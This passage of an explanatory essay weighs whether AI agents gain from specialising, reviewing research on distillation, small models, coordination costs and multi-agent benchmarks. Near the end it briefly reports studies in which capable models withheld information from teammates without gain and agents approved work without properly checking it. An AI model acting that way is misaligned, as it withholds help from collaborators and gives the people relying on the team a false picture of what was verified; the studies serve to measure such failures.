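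Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, turned this into a numerical prediction. They adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speed-up from adding processors when part of a job has to run in sequence. Their formula for the speed-up from a second generalist is

*S* = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …),

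where *f* is the share of the total time that a step takes and *s* is how much faster the step goes with a second agent. For example, suppose a job has two steps of equal length. If two agents can do both steps side by side, *S* is 2. If one step needs a machine that only one agent can use at a time, *S* is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. If both steps need such machines, *S* is 1, and adding a generalist gains nothing. The prediction is that agents specialise more when *S* is low.

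The researchers tested it in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and deliver soup. They created 3,200 environments from 14 kitchen layouts by varying the recipes and the numbers of pots and other workstations. In each environment, they trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and kept the most successful of five training runs. They scored specialisation from 0 (both agents divided their actions among the subtasks in the same proportions) to 1 (the agents had no subtask in common).

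About 75 per cent of the pairs scored at least 0.5 for specialisation, and roughly half of all pairs were almost fully specialised. As expected, pairs tended to specialise less where the predicted speed-up was greater, though the correlation was moderate (−0.486). Adding a second pot lowered the average specialisation score from 0.77 to 0.57. Narrow passages raised it, from 0.61 in the most open kitchens to 0.86 in the most congested.

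Larger kitchens also produced more specialists, even after the researchers accounted for bottlenecks, so they ran a second experiment using only kitchens of five squares by five. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and the predicted speed-up alone correctly classified about 91 per cent of the test cases as high or low in specialisation. The average specialisation score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

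These results support the prediction about bottlenecks, but specialised agents did not always perform better. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy. For three-onion soup, where the best strategy was for both agents to be generalists, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents seem to have specialised because it was easier to learn than the best strategy. The paper concludes that this happens even when the area agents can explore stays the same, but its detailed results show no significant increase in specialisation under that condition.

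Agents may therefore learn to specialise because of a weakness in their training. To tell whether the roles that emerge in an AI group raise its output, researchers would need to compare it with a well-trained group of generalists.

The agents here were small networks trained from scratch, so the numbers won't carry over directly to language models. The logic may carry over, and it often favours generalists for office work, because forty agents can open forty copies of a document without queuing. They would still have to queue for a laboratory instrument, a shared test system or a manager who must approve every payment. The formula also leaves out the effort of coordinating more agents, which limits how large a team can usefully grow. It assumes equal skill and no penalty for switching tasks, so it covers only some of the reasons for specialising.

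### Stored solutions and new problems

Proponents of the body analogy offer two further arguments with AI in mind. The simpler one is that every mind has a finite budget, so whatever it puts into one ability it must take from another. This is true, but whether specialising is better depends on the shape of the returns. In the two-task model every agent has the same finite budget, and generalists still produce twice as much as specialists when *a* is 0.5.

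The more interesting argument for specialisation is about reusing knowledge. An agent can solve a problem from scratch, by searching through possibilities, or reuse a solution that someone has already found. People usually reuse solutions. They look up how to repair a tap, and scientists read earlier papers before starting an experiment. Proponents expect that as a civilisation accumulates solutions, fewer of its problems will need fresh work. Solving problems from scratch would then become a rare occupation for specialists, each in a narrow field, while most minds would find and adapt existing solutions.

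Proponents picture solved problems as the inside of a sphere and new ones as its surface. When the radius doubles, the surface grows fourfold and the volume eightfold, so new problems become a smaller share of the total. They acknowledge that this is a metaphor, and its implications depend on the number of dimensions. The outermost 1 per cent of the radius holds about 3 per cent of the volume in three dimensions, but about 63 per cent in a hundred. If problems can differ in a hundred independent ways, most of what a civilisation knows may lie close to something it doesn't know.

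Even if new problems become rare, solving them may still use much of a civilisation's computing, because each one takes far more work than looking up a known answer. Suppose a civilisation faces a million problems a day and can look up the answers to 99 per cent of them. If a lookup takes 1 unit of computing and a fresh solution takes 1,000, the lookups use 990,000 units and the fresh solutions use 10 million. About 91 per cent of the computing still goes to problems that nobody has solved before. Proponents accept that cheaper computing would also make fresh solutions cheaper, but they expect better storage and communication to outweigh this effect. That depends on whether storage and communication costs fall faster than computing costs.

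Reusing solutions has its own difficulties. Storage may be the smallest, although proponents think a store of whole pieces of minds could become enormous. Searching a good index is also fast. If each step halves the remaining entries, finding one among a billion takes about 30 steps, and among a million billion about 50. But such an index only works if the agent knows what to look for, and recognising that an old solution fits a new problem can take nearly as much understanding as solving the problem.

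A stored solution may also stop working when the technology around it changes. Many websites from the 1990s no longer work in current browsers, and programs stop running when the software they depend on changes. Somebody has to convert old material, test it and remove what has become wrong. Proponents compare this to the upkeep of machinery in the Solow–Swan model, a standard model of economic growth. In that model, an economy without technical progress eventually stops growing because all its investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment. Similarly, if 5 per cent of stored solutions become unusable each year and a civilisation can repair or create 100 a year, the store stops growing at 2,000. Better technology raises that limit. However, repairs often require someone to work out again why a solution was correct, so upkeep adds to the problem-solving that the store was supposed to make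 rare.

Distance also makes it harder to divide the work. A spacecraft in another star system would wait years for an answer from home, so it would need to solve many problems itself. Proponents accept this and expect self-sufficient minds to survive at the edges of a civilisation. On Earth, the same applies to a machine with a poor connection, such as a robot in deep water.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a large store of solutions leads to narrow agents. Human libraries are useful to specialists partly because no person can read everything in them. A language model takes in a large part of the written record during training and can apply it to questions in law, medicine and programming without calling another agent. Proponents themselves say such models make existing knowledge much easier to find and apply to a new problem. A growing store could therefore produce agents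 that rarely solve problems from scratch but are broader than any human expert.

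## Whether general models make specialists unnecessary

General models keep overtaking narrow ones, which is the most serious objection to the premise that specialising is worthwhile. A developer can train one large model on text from every field, and much of what it learns in one field helps it in others. The developer also spreads the cost of training over every use. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and serves a thousand occupations. Each occupation's share is then $100,000. A narrow model for one occupation might cost only $1 million to train, but that is ten times the occupation's share of the general model. To justify the extra cost, the narrow model would have to be much better at the job or much cheaper to run.

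### The record so far

The best-known contests between general and specialist models date from 2023. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a model with 50 billion parameters (individual weights) on text that was about half financial. Within months, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 beat it on several standard tests of financial language. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for the field, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then specialised GPT-4 through better instructions and examples, without changing its weights, and it scored more than 90%.

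A few years ago, one proponent of the body analogy predicted that AI systems would become more specialised. In 2026 the same writer conceded that events had fairly convincingly refuted this, because general systems had become more dominant as they became more capable.

Narrow training still helps in some recent comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a general model and an experimental variant, Speciale, which the company trained only on reasoning data. Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It reasoned better than DeepSeek's general model but, by DeepSeek's account, only about as well as Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's general model at the time. Some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning, because DeepSeek penalised Speciale less for length.

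*HuluOPD* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters outscored four much larger open models on medical tests, including one with seven times as many parameters. That model came from the same medical family, however, so the result is weak evidence of how the small one would do against the strongest general models.

### Specialists as a stage of training

Several developers now train specialists, transfer their skills to one general model, and release only the general model. For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialists from a single base model in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, coding by agents and searching by agents. It then trained the final model on examples the specialists produced, which is a form of distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model trained on these examples was only slightly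 worse than the specialists, and more reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later version with more than ten specialist teachers. The student model writes its own answers, and at each token it compares its probabilities for the next token with those of a teacher. Training reduces the sum

*w*₁*D*(*S*‖*T*₁) + *w*₂*D*(*S*‖*T*₂) + …,

where *S* is the student, each *T* is a teacher and each *w* sets how much that teacher counts. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It adds up *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives each a 50% chance while the mathematics teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the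 student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.06. Because the student practises on its own answers, the teachers correct the mistakes it actually makes.

Other developers use similar methods. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, in areas including mathematics, web search and safety. Each has 250 billion parameters, so the developers could not keep them all on their processors at once and swapped them in as needed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two rounds of merging for the Super model. The developers retired the reasoning and agent teachers before the second round because the student had already learned from them.

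How much of the specialists' skill the merged model keeps depends on the method. A common measure is recovery, the share of the specialists' improvement over the base model that the merged model retains. If the base model scores 40, a specialist 60 and the merged model 55, recovery is 75%. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports 97.0% recovery from six specialists that handle images as well as text, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), a small model recovered only 35.6% at first. One cause was that the training added up errors token by token, so a domain's influence depended on its amount of text rather than its number of questions. After the researchers corrected this and a related problem, recovery rose to 83.4%.

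A merged model can also be better overall than any of its teachers without matching each teacher in that teacher's speciality. In *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026), the merged model closed only about 24% of the gap between the strongest mathematics teacher and an imaginary model that equals the best teacher on every test. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that its merged model equals or exceeds the best teacher in most domains, but this is a developer's assessment of its own product.

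These pipelines produce deep specialisation by weights inside the laboratory but none in the model that customers use. Rosen's argument helps to explain why, since a skill earns more when every copy of the released model can use it. Still, developers would hardly train a dozen specialists if one training run on everything worked equally well. DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with distillation, which *DeepSeek-V4* says practically avoids the performance loss that mixed training often causes. Skills seem to interfere with one another during training, but developers can reduce the problem without keeping the skills in separate models.

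### What merged models lose

Most of these results come from tests close to what the teachers taught. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested students on problems less similar to that material. They trained three mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a different set of problems for each, then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of the original model. On two easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on average. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 percentage points below the original model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

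Narrow training had therefore damaged the models' ability to solve harder problems in the same subject, and distillation passed much of that damage on to the students. Merging two or three specialists at once caused an average loss of 11.2 points. The teachers were only part of the cause, since the students still lost 3 points on the hard problems when the researchers used a larger general model as the teacher instead. Using better teachers and broader training data together removed the loss.

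Wang and colleagues also tested whether skills learned separately work together. One student learned programming from one teacher and handling long documents from another. It improved at both, but on programming tasks that involved long documents it did about as well as the original model. In three such combinations, the students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher on the combined task. A model can therefore pass a test in every component skill and still do poorly at a job that needs them together. This doesn't support using narrow agents instead, because the teachers here came from outside the student's training line, and such teachers are often stronger general models.

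The experiments used small student models and fairly narrow training data, so large developers may lose less. The result about specialists is more useful for the body analogy, which requires specialists to lose abilities they once had. Training a model for one task can cause this loss even when nobody intends it.

### Small models for narrow jobs

The case for specialists is stronger on price than on accuracy. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, points out that most requests inside an agent system are repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. A small model, meaning one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, can handle these. In 2025 that meant a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one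 with 70 to 175 billion.

The paper also describes how to replace a large model gradually. The operator records the requests that agents send to the large model, groups similar ones, and collects perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The operator then trains a small model on the examples for each group, and that model takes over the task. The process repeats as new records come in. A specialist can also be trained to reply in exactly the format that the surrounding software requires, which reduces formatting errors.

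The paper's accuracy figures are dated. It cites a model with 8 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using tools, but newer models have long since replaced both. A more lasting objection is that a larger model of the same generation tends to do better even at narrow tasks. The paper argues that extra training or more time to reason can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents usually break complex jobs into simple steps. This is plausible for tasks like extracting dates, but less so for tasks where an unusual case requires wide knowledge.

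Economies of scale also favour general models over small specialists, because a general model can stay busy with requests of every kind. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per token as a large one when both are fully busy. If the small model's server is busy 5% of the time and the large one's 60%, the small model costs about 20% more per token. If the small model's server is instead busy 20% of the time, the small model costs 70% less. According to the paper, this question is still open and the answer depends on the case.

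DeepSeek has moved some narrow tasks from a small model to its main one. Before a chatbot answers, a model has to determine whether to search the web and what to search for. Companies usually give such tasks to a separate small model, which must process the conversation from the beginning. The main model has already processed it and stored the intermediate results, so in V4 DeepSeek has the main model do these tasks whenever a special marker follows the text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this shortens the wait for users and removes the need to maintain an extra model.

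General models are also starting to need less computation to run. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 13 billion for each token, so it needs not much more computation per token than a small model. It still needs far more memory and would not fit on a phone. Before the final stages of training, it beat V3.2, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on most of DeepSeek's tests. Larger models still have broader knowledge. On a test of short factual questions, also before the final stages of training, V4-Flash answered 30% correctly and the much larger V4-Pro answered 55%.

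Small specialists can be worthwhile for common, simple tasks that keep a server busy. But a group of this kind would not be much like a body, because the specialists depend on the large model much more than it depends on them, as in a service that sends only its difficult questions to a large model. The specialists also learn their tasks from the large model's records.

### Services and protein folding

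Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an influential account of specialised AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a growing range of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do everything people expect from an AGI, including learning new jobs, without any one agent pursuing broad goals of its own.

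Critics objected that somebody would have to combine all these services, and that an agent trained on whole jobs might do better. Ngo's point that modules fit together more closely when developers optimise them jointly supports this objection. So far, companies do sell AI as services for bounded tasks, as Drexler described, but the same general language model often provides many of them.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent defence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. They argue partly from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method works best on every possible problem. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it tried to learn infinitely many. Both points count against a system that is good at every possible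 task, but they matter less for the jobs people want done, which are limited in number and share many of the same skills, such as using language, doing arithmetic and reasoning about cause and effect.

Their stronger argument is negative transfer, where learning one task makes a model worse at another because the tasks compete for capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. They cite AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein shapes and far surpassed earlier methods. They doubt that a system also built to fold laundry could predict protein shapes as well, unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of itself.

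That exception is a large concession, because a general model with specialised parts inside would still be one model to its users. AlphaFold is also a tool, not an agent. A general agent can use it as an accountant uses a calculator, so its success is better evidence for narrow tools than for narrow agents. Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. If developers built systems that learned quickly enough, permanent specialists would become less useful, since one system could learn each job when it came up.

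### Different minds, or different voices in one

Another argument for having many models is that they make different mistakes. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that difficult discoveries usually come from groups whose members think differently, because such groups explore more approaches and settle on an answer less quickly. Their example is peptic ulcers. Early studies favoured stomach acid as the cause, and research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued and eventually found that bacteria were responsible.

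They doubt that one model can get the same benefit by criticising itself, since its criticism would have the same gaps in knowledge. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. Three copies of one model that share a blind spot could still miss one in ten. The same objection applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose experts train together towards one objective.

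This argument is theoretical and, more importantly, supports diversity rather than specialisation. Ten separately trained generalists working on the same problem could be very diverse without dividing the work. Singer and Garzino Demo also accept that copies of one model can offer useful variety if, say, one reasons as an economist and another as a political theorist. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about a model that plays its own critic.

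Some reasoning models already argue with themselves, without being told to, in the intermediate steps they write before answering (the chain of thought). In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) discuss a study that two of them co-wrote on two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The chains of thought resembled conversations in which speakers with different points of view raise questions, object and reach agreement, which the study calls a "society of thought". By their account, encouraging such conversation showed that it partly causes the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to converse this way, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made it more common.

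A single model obtained some of the benefit of discussion by debating internally, without a second model. The voices in that debate come from the same weights and share one context, so they are not separate agents. Evans and colleagues conclude that intelligence is social and that progress will come from societies of agents, but the finding is at least as good evidence that progress will come from single models. To find out whether separate minds do better, researchers would have to compare this internal debate with one between separately trained models that use the same amount of computing.

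Generalist agents would also fit well in the future that Evans and colleagues describe. In one of their scenarios, an agent faced with a hard problem copies itself, gives the copies different subtasks and recombines the results. They also compare agent institutions to a courtroom, which needs someone to be the judge, but not any particular person. If any capable agent can fill a role, the group depends on the role being filled and hardly at all on which agent fills it.

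### The internalisation gap

Proponents of the body analogy use the term "internalisation gap" for the benefit of separate minds that one mind cannot reproduce by absorbing them or running its own specialists. Suppose a company's model leaves 100 errors in a large program. A rival's model would find 80 of them and a copy of the first model would find 50, so the gap is 30 errors. If the company trains another model on different data, and that model finds 70, the gap shrinks to 10. The need for diverse models therefore does not by itself imply a need for independent ones, since one owner can train several.

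The gap would disappear if a more capable mind could always do anything a less capable one can, and so run its own version of any useful specialist. Proponents call this assumption strategy stealing, but they see reasons to doubt it. Extra intelligence may use more resources than it brings in. A mind that is better overall may be worse at some particular task. And some strategies depend on one's position. For example, an ordinary person who gave the same orders as a president would not be obeyed.

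A separate AI can be useful simply because it is independent. Evans and colleagues suggest that a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring algorithm discriminates. The company could run an equally skilled auditor of its own, but outsiders would have less reason to trust it.

A gap of zero would remove the need for independent minds but not necessarily for specialists, since one large mind could still run thousands of narrow ones. Proponents can therefore accept that general systems have beaten specialised ones and still expect specialisation within general systems. This position is consistent, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because proponents could cite the success of either kind of system as support. It also requires narrow parts to have a lasting advantage within a general system. At present, developers merge many of their specialists before release.

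## What coordination costs and when it cancels the gain

If coordination costs grow faster than the gains from specialising as a group adds members, the group has a best size, and further specialisation makes it worse off. AI agents could become like the cells of a body only if that size were very large.

### The best size for a team

Economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled this trade-off in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). They thought that the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market does. Adam Smith had argued that market size sets the limit. A village, for example, can't keep a full-time violin maker busy.

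In a simple form of their model, a team has *n* members, and each does a narrower part of the work as the team grows. Specialising brings each member a benefit of *b* × *n*^*t*, and coordination costs each member *c* × *n*^*k*. The numbers *b* and *c* set the level of benefit and cost, while *t* and *k* set how fast they grow. If *k* is greater than *t*, the cost eventually catches up. The best size is the one where a further member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit, so that *tb* × *n*^(*t*−1) = *kc* × *n*^(*k*−1). Solving for *n* gives

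*n*\* = (*tb* / *kc*)^(1/(*k*−*t*)).

With *b* = 10, *t* = 0.5, *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the best size is 100 members.

| Members | Benefit per member | Coordination cost per member | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

If *c* falls by half, the best size rises to 400, and each member has 100 left over. This supports the expectation that fast communication will produce enormous collectives, but only if *t*, which measures how much members keep gaining as their roles become narrower, is high enough. With *t* at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the best team has two members, and halving *c* raises that only to about five. Copies of one model that differ only in their instructions may have a low *t*, since they have little to gain from narrower roles.

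### Too many conversations, and steps that have to wait

Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Someone has to train the newcomers, and every pair of members may need to talk. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 people, 45 for 10 and 4,950 for 100. Each member of a team of 100 has 99 possible partners, so the coordination work per member rises roughly in proportion to team size, as it does in the table.

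A coordinator can cut the number of connections. If 99 members of a 100-member team talk only to the coordinator, the team needs 99 connections instead of 4,950. But the coordinator then has to read 99 reports, and everyone else may have to wait for a reply.

Waiting would limit a team even if communication were free. In the basic form of Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a job can run in parallel, *s* agents speed it up by a factor of

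*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a job takes one agent 20 hours, and 19 hours of that work can run in parallel. The remaining hour of work takes an hour however many agents join, so a team can never be more than 20 times as fast as one agent. If only half the job can run in parallel, the team can be at most twice as fast.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on teams of language models. The lead researcher of the earlier kitchen experiments also worked on this study. Teams of one to five identical agents wrote software divided into 20 pieces. In the most parallel version, 18 pieces were independent of one another, while in the most sequential, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the pieces in advance, so the agents had little to negotiate.

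Under Amdahl's law, five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 1.7 times when half can, and 1.2 times when 20% can. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and teams on the most sequential jobs gained almost nothing. Even on the most parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and of Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while the shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant. When agents chose their own pieces of the work, Mieczkowski and colleagues found further problems known from computer networks, such as conflicting changes and time lost to messages.

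One formula covers both the waiting and the conversations. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) treats Amdahl's law as a special case of the universal scalability law, under which *N* workers speed up a job by

*S* = *N* / (1 + *α*(*N* − 1) + *βN*(*N* − 1)).

Here *α* is the share of the job that has to run in sequence, and *β* is the overhead of keeping each pair of workers consistent. If *β* is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and 100 workers with an *α* of 0.05 finish about 17 times as fast as one. With the same *α* and a *β* of 0.001, the speed-up peaks at about 9 with 31 workers and drops to about 6 with 100, so the extra 69 workers slow the job down, as Brooks warned.

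### One agent against a team with the same budget

Teams of agents usually process more tokens than a single agent, and a single agent also tends to do better when it can think for longer. So if a team wins with ten times the tokens, the extra tokens may explain the win. To measure what working as a team adds, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same token budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

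*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, the measure behind the specialisation index described earlier. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

Both conditions can fail. Models overlook things in long texts, and a clear summary may help a model more than the original would. If the material is too long for one context, no single agent sees all of *C*. The theorem is a good reason not to split up work that fits comfortably in one agent's context, but most arguments for large collectives concern work that is too large for that.

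Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including a chain of agents that each took one step and a pair that debated. The budget covered only reasoning tokens.

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, and the teams answered between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent reached 42.6%, and three of the five teams came within a percentage point of it. Most teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but according to Tran and Kiela, neither can reason usefully with so few.

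They also tested one of the models, Qwen3, on damaged text. The chain of agents beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, but not when they deleted the same share or added irrelevant sentences. Teams therefore seem to help when the text can mislead a single line of reasoning, and to help less when it is merely incomplete.

The single agent and the chain also made different mistakes. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the chain on 72. The single agent scored 33%, and a judge that always picked the correct answer when only one of them had it would have scored 39%. This is a small-scale example of the internalisation gap, although both sides ran the same model, so its owner could capture the benefit without an outside partner.

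The experiments involved no tools or long projects. Tran and Kiela also limited how much reasoning the models could use but didn't make them reach the limit, so the two sides did not always use the same amount.

### 260 configurations on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, and it includes tools. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), combining each model with five architectures, or ways of organising the work. This gave 260 configurations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. One architecture was a single agent, and the other four were teams, usually with three working agents.

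- In an *independent* team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents discuss the task among themselves over several rounds.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to one another.

The table shows how often the single agent succeeded, averaged over models, and how much better or worse the teams did relative to it.

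| Type of work (benchmark) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

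Adding agents made almost no difference on average (−0.3% across all teams and benchmarks), but it made a very large difference to particular kinds of work. The best financial team, which was centralised, raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the worst planning team, which was independent, lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%.

The records of individual runs help to explain the contrast. A company's news, official filings and operations can be studied separately, so three agents covered more material than one. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third crafted the wall.

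A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 58% more turns, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues calculated these increases from turns, although they call them message overhead, so even the independent teams have some overhead despite their agents never writing to one another. Every system had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, which, if spread evenly, is about 670 per turn for a single agent and about 110 for a hybrid team.

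The budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues also report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. If the teams had extra tokens, their losses look worse and their gains less impressive.

### Two ways to count errors

According to the study, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, because the single agent already failed on more than half the tasks.

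The larger figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. For example, if one agent misreads a date and two others build on the mistake, the traces include a lot of wasted work even if somebody notices it before the end.

The other measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. This measure is the relevant one for a user who only cares whether the task gets done. The larger figures matter to whoever pays for the computing or has to find out what went wrong.

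Checking by an orchestrator probably helps, since centralised teams failed on 53.7% of tasks, almost the same rate as single agents. But error amplification had no significant effect on performance in a statistical model that included other features of the teams.

### The 45% threshold and other limits

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is partly because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 11% in relative terms, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

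The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the precise number suggests. The researchers' statistical model includes a term for how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. The term is negative, as expected, with a *p*-value of 0.004, so a result this strong would be very unlikely if there were no effect. But the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't independent observations. When the researchers allowed for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The single agent's score still reliably predicted performance in general, but this mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for several.

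The 45% threshold comes from dividing one of the model's coefficients by another, and the numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The averages in the table also include exceptions to the threshold. The best team gained 5.6% on office tasks even though they were above it, and almost nothing on command-line tasks even though they were below it.

The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software repair and command-line tasks, though each combination used only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues), calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems about right.

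The full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance on configurations held back from the fitting (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version, with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination added little to the prediction of scores. The full model was better at ranking architectures and correctly identified the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations. But when the researchers applied it to three newer AI models doing web research, it predicted each time that hybrid teams would do best, and centralised or decentralised teams did better.

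No model in the study is newer than 2025, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. A more important limit for the body analogy is that the experiments varied which agents could talk to each other but hardly varied specialisation. In the main comparisons, all the agents in a team ran the same model with the same tools. The researchers also tried 13 mixed teams, but these combined stronger and weaker general models rather than experts in different fields. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The study is good evidence about the overhead of coordination among generalists, but it leaves open how much real specialists could gain to offset it.

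### How teams fail

Some coordination costs come from mistakes that a better design might prevent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts such mistakes into 14 types in three groups. Specification failures include ignoring the assigned role or task. Alignment failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring what another agent wrote and not asking when something is unclear. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving work without checking it properly. People who independently sorted the same failures mostly agreed (a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

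A single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early, so only the failures between agents are specific to teams. Kim and colleagues, who built on this taxonomy, found these in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams, 3.2% for decentralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules. Centralised teams also left out established facts less often than single agents did. So an orchestrator can prevent some mistakes and cause others, and the balance depends on the design.

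*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help each other for free. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers controlled one side of the communication to distinguish inability from unwillingness, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that held back. These models are no longer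 current, but the experiment shows that losses from poor coordination can come partly from a model's habits, which training or better rules could change.

### How many agents

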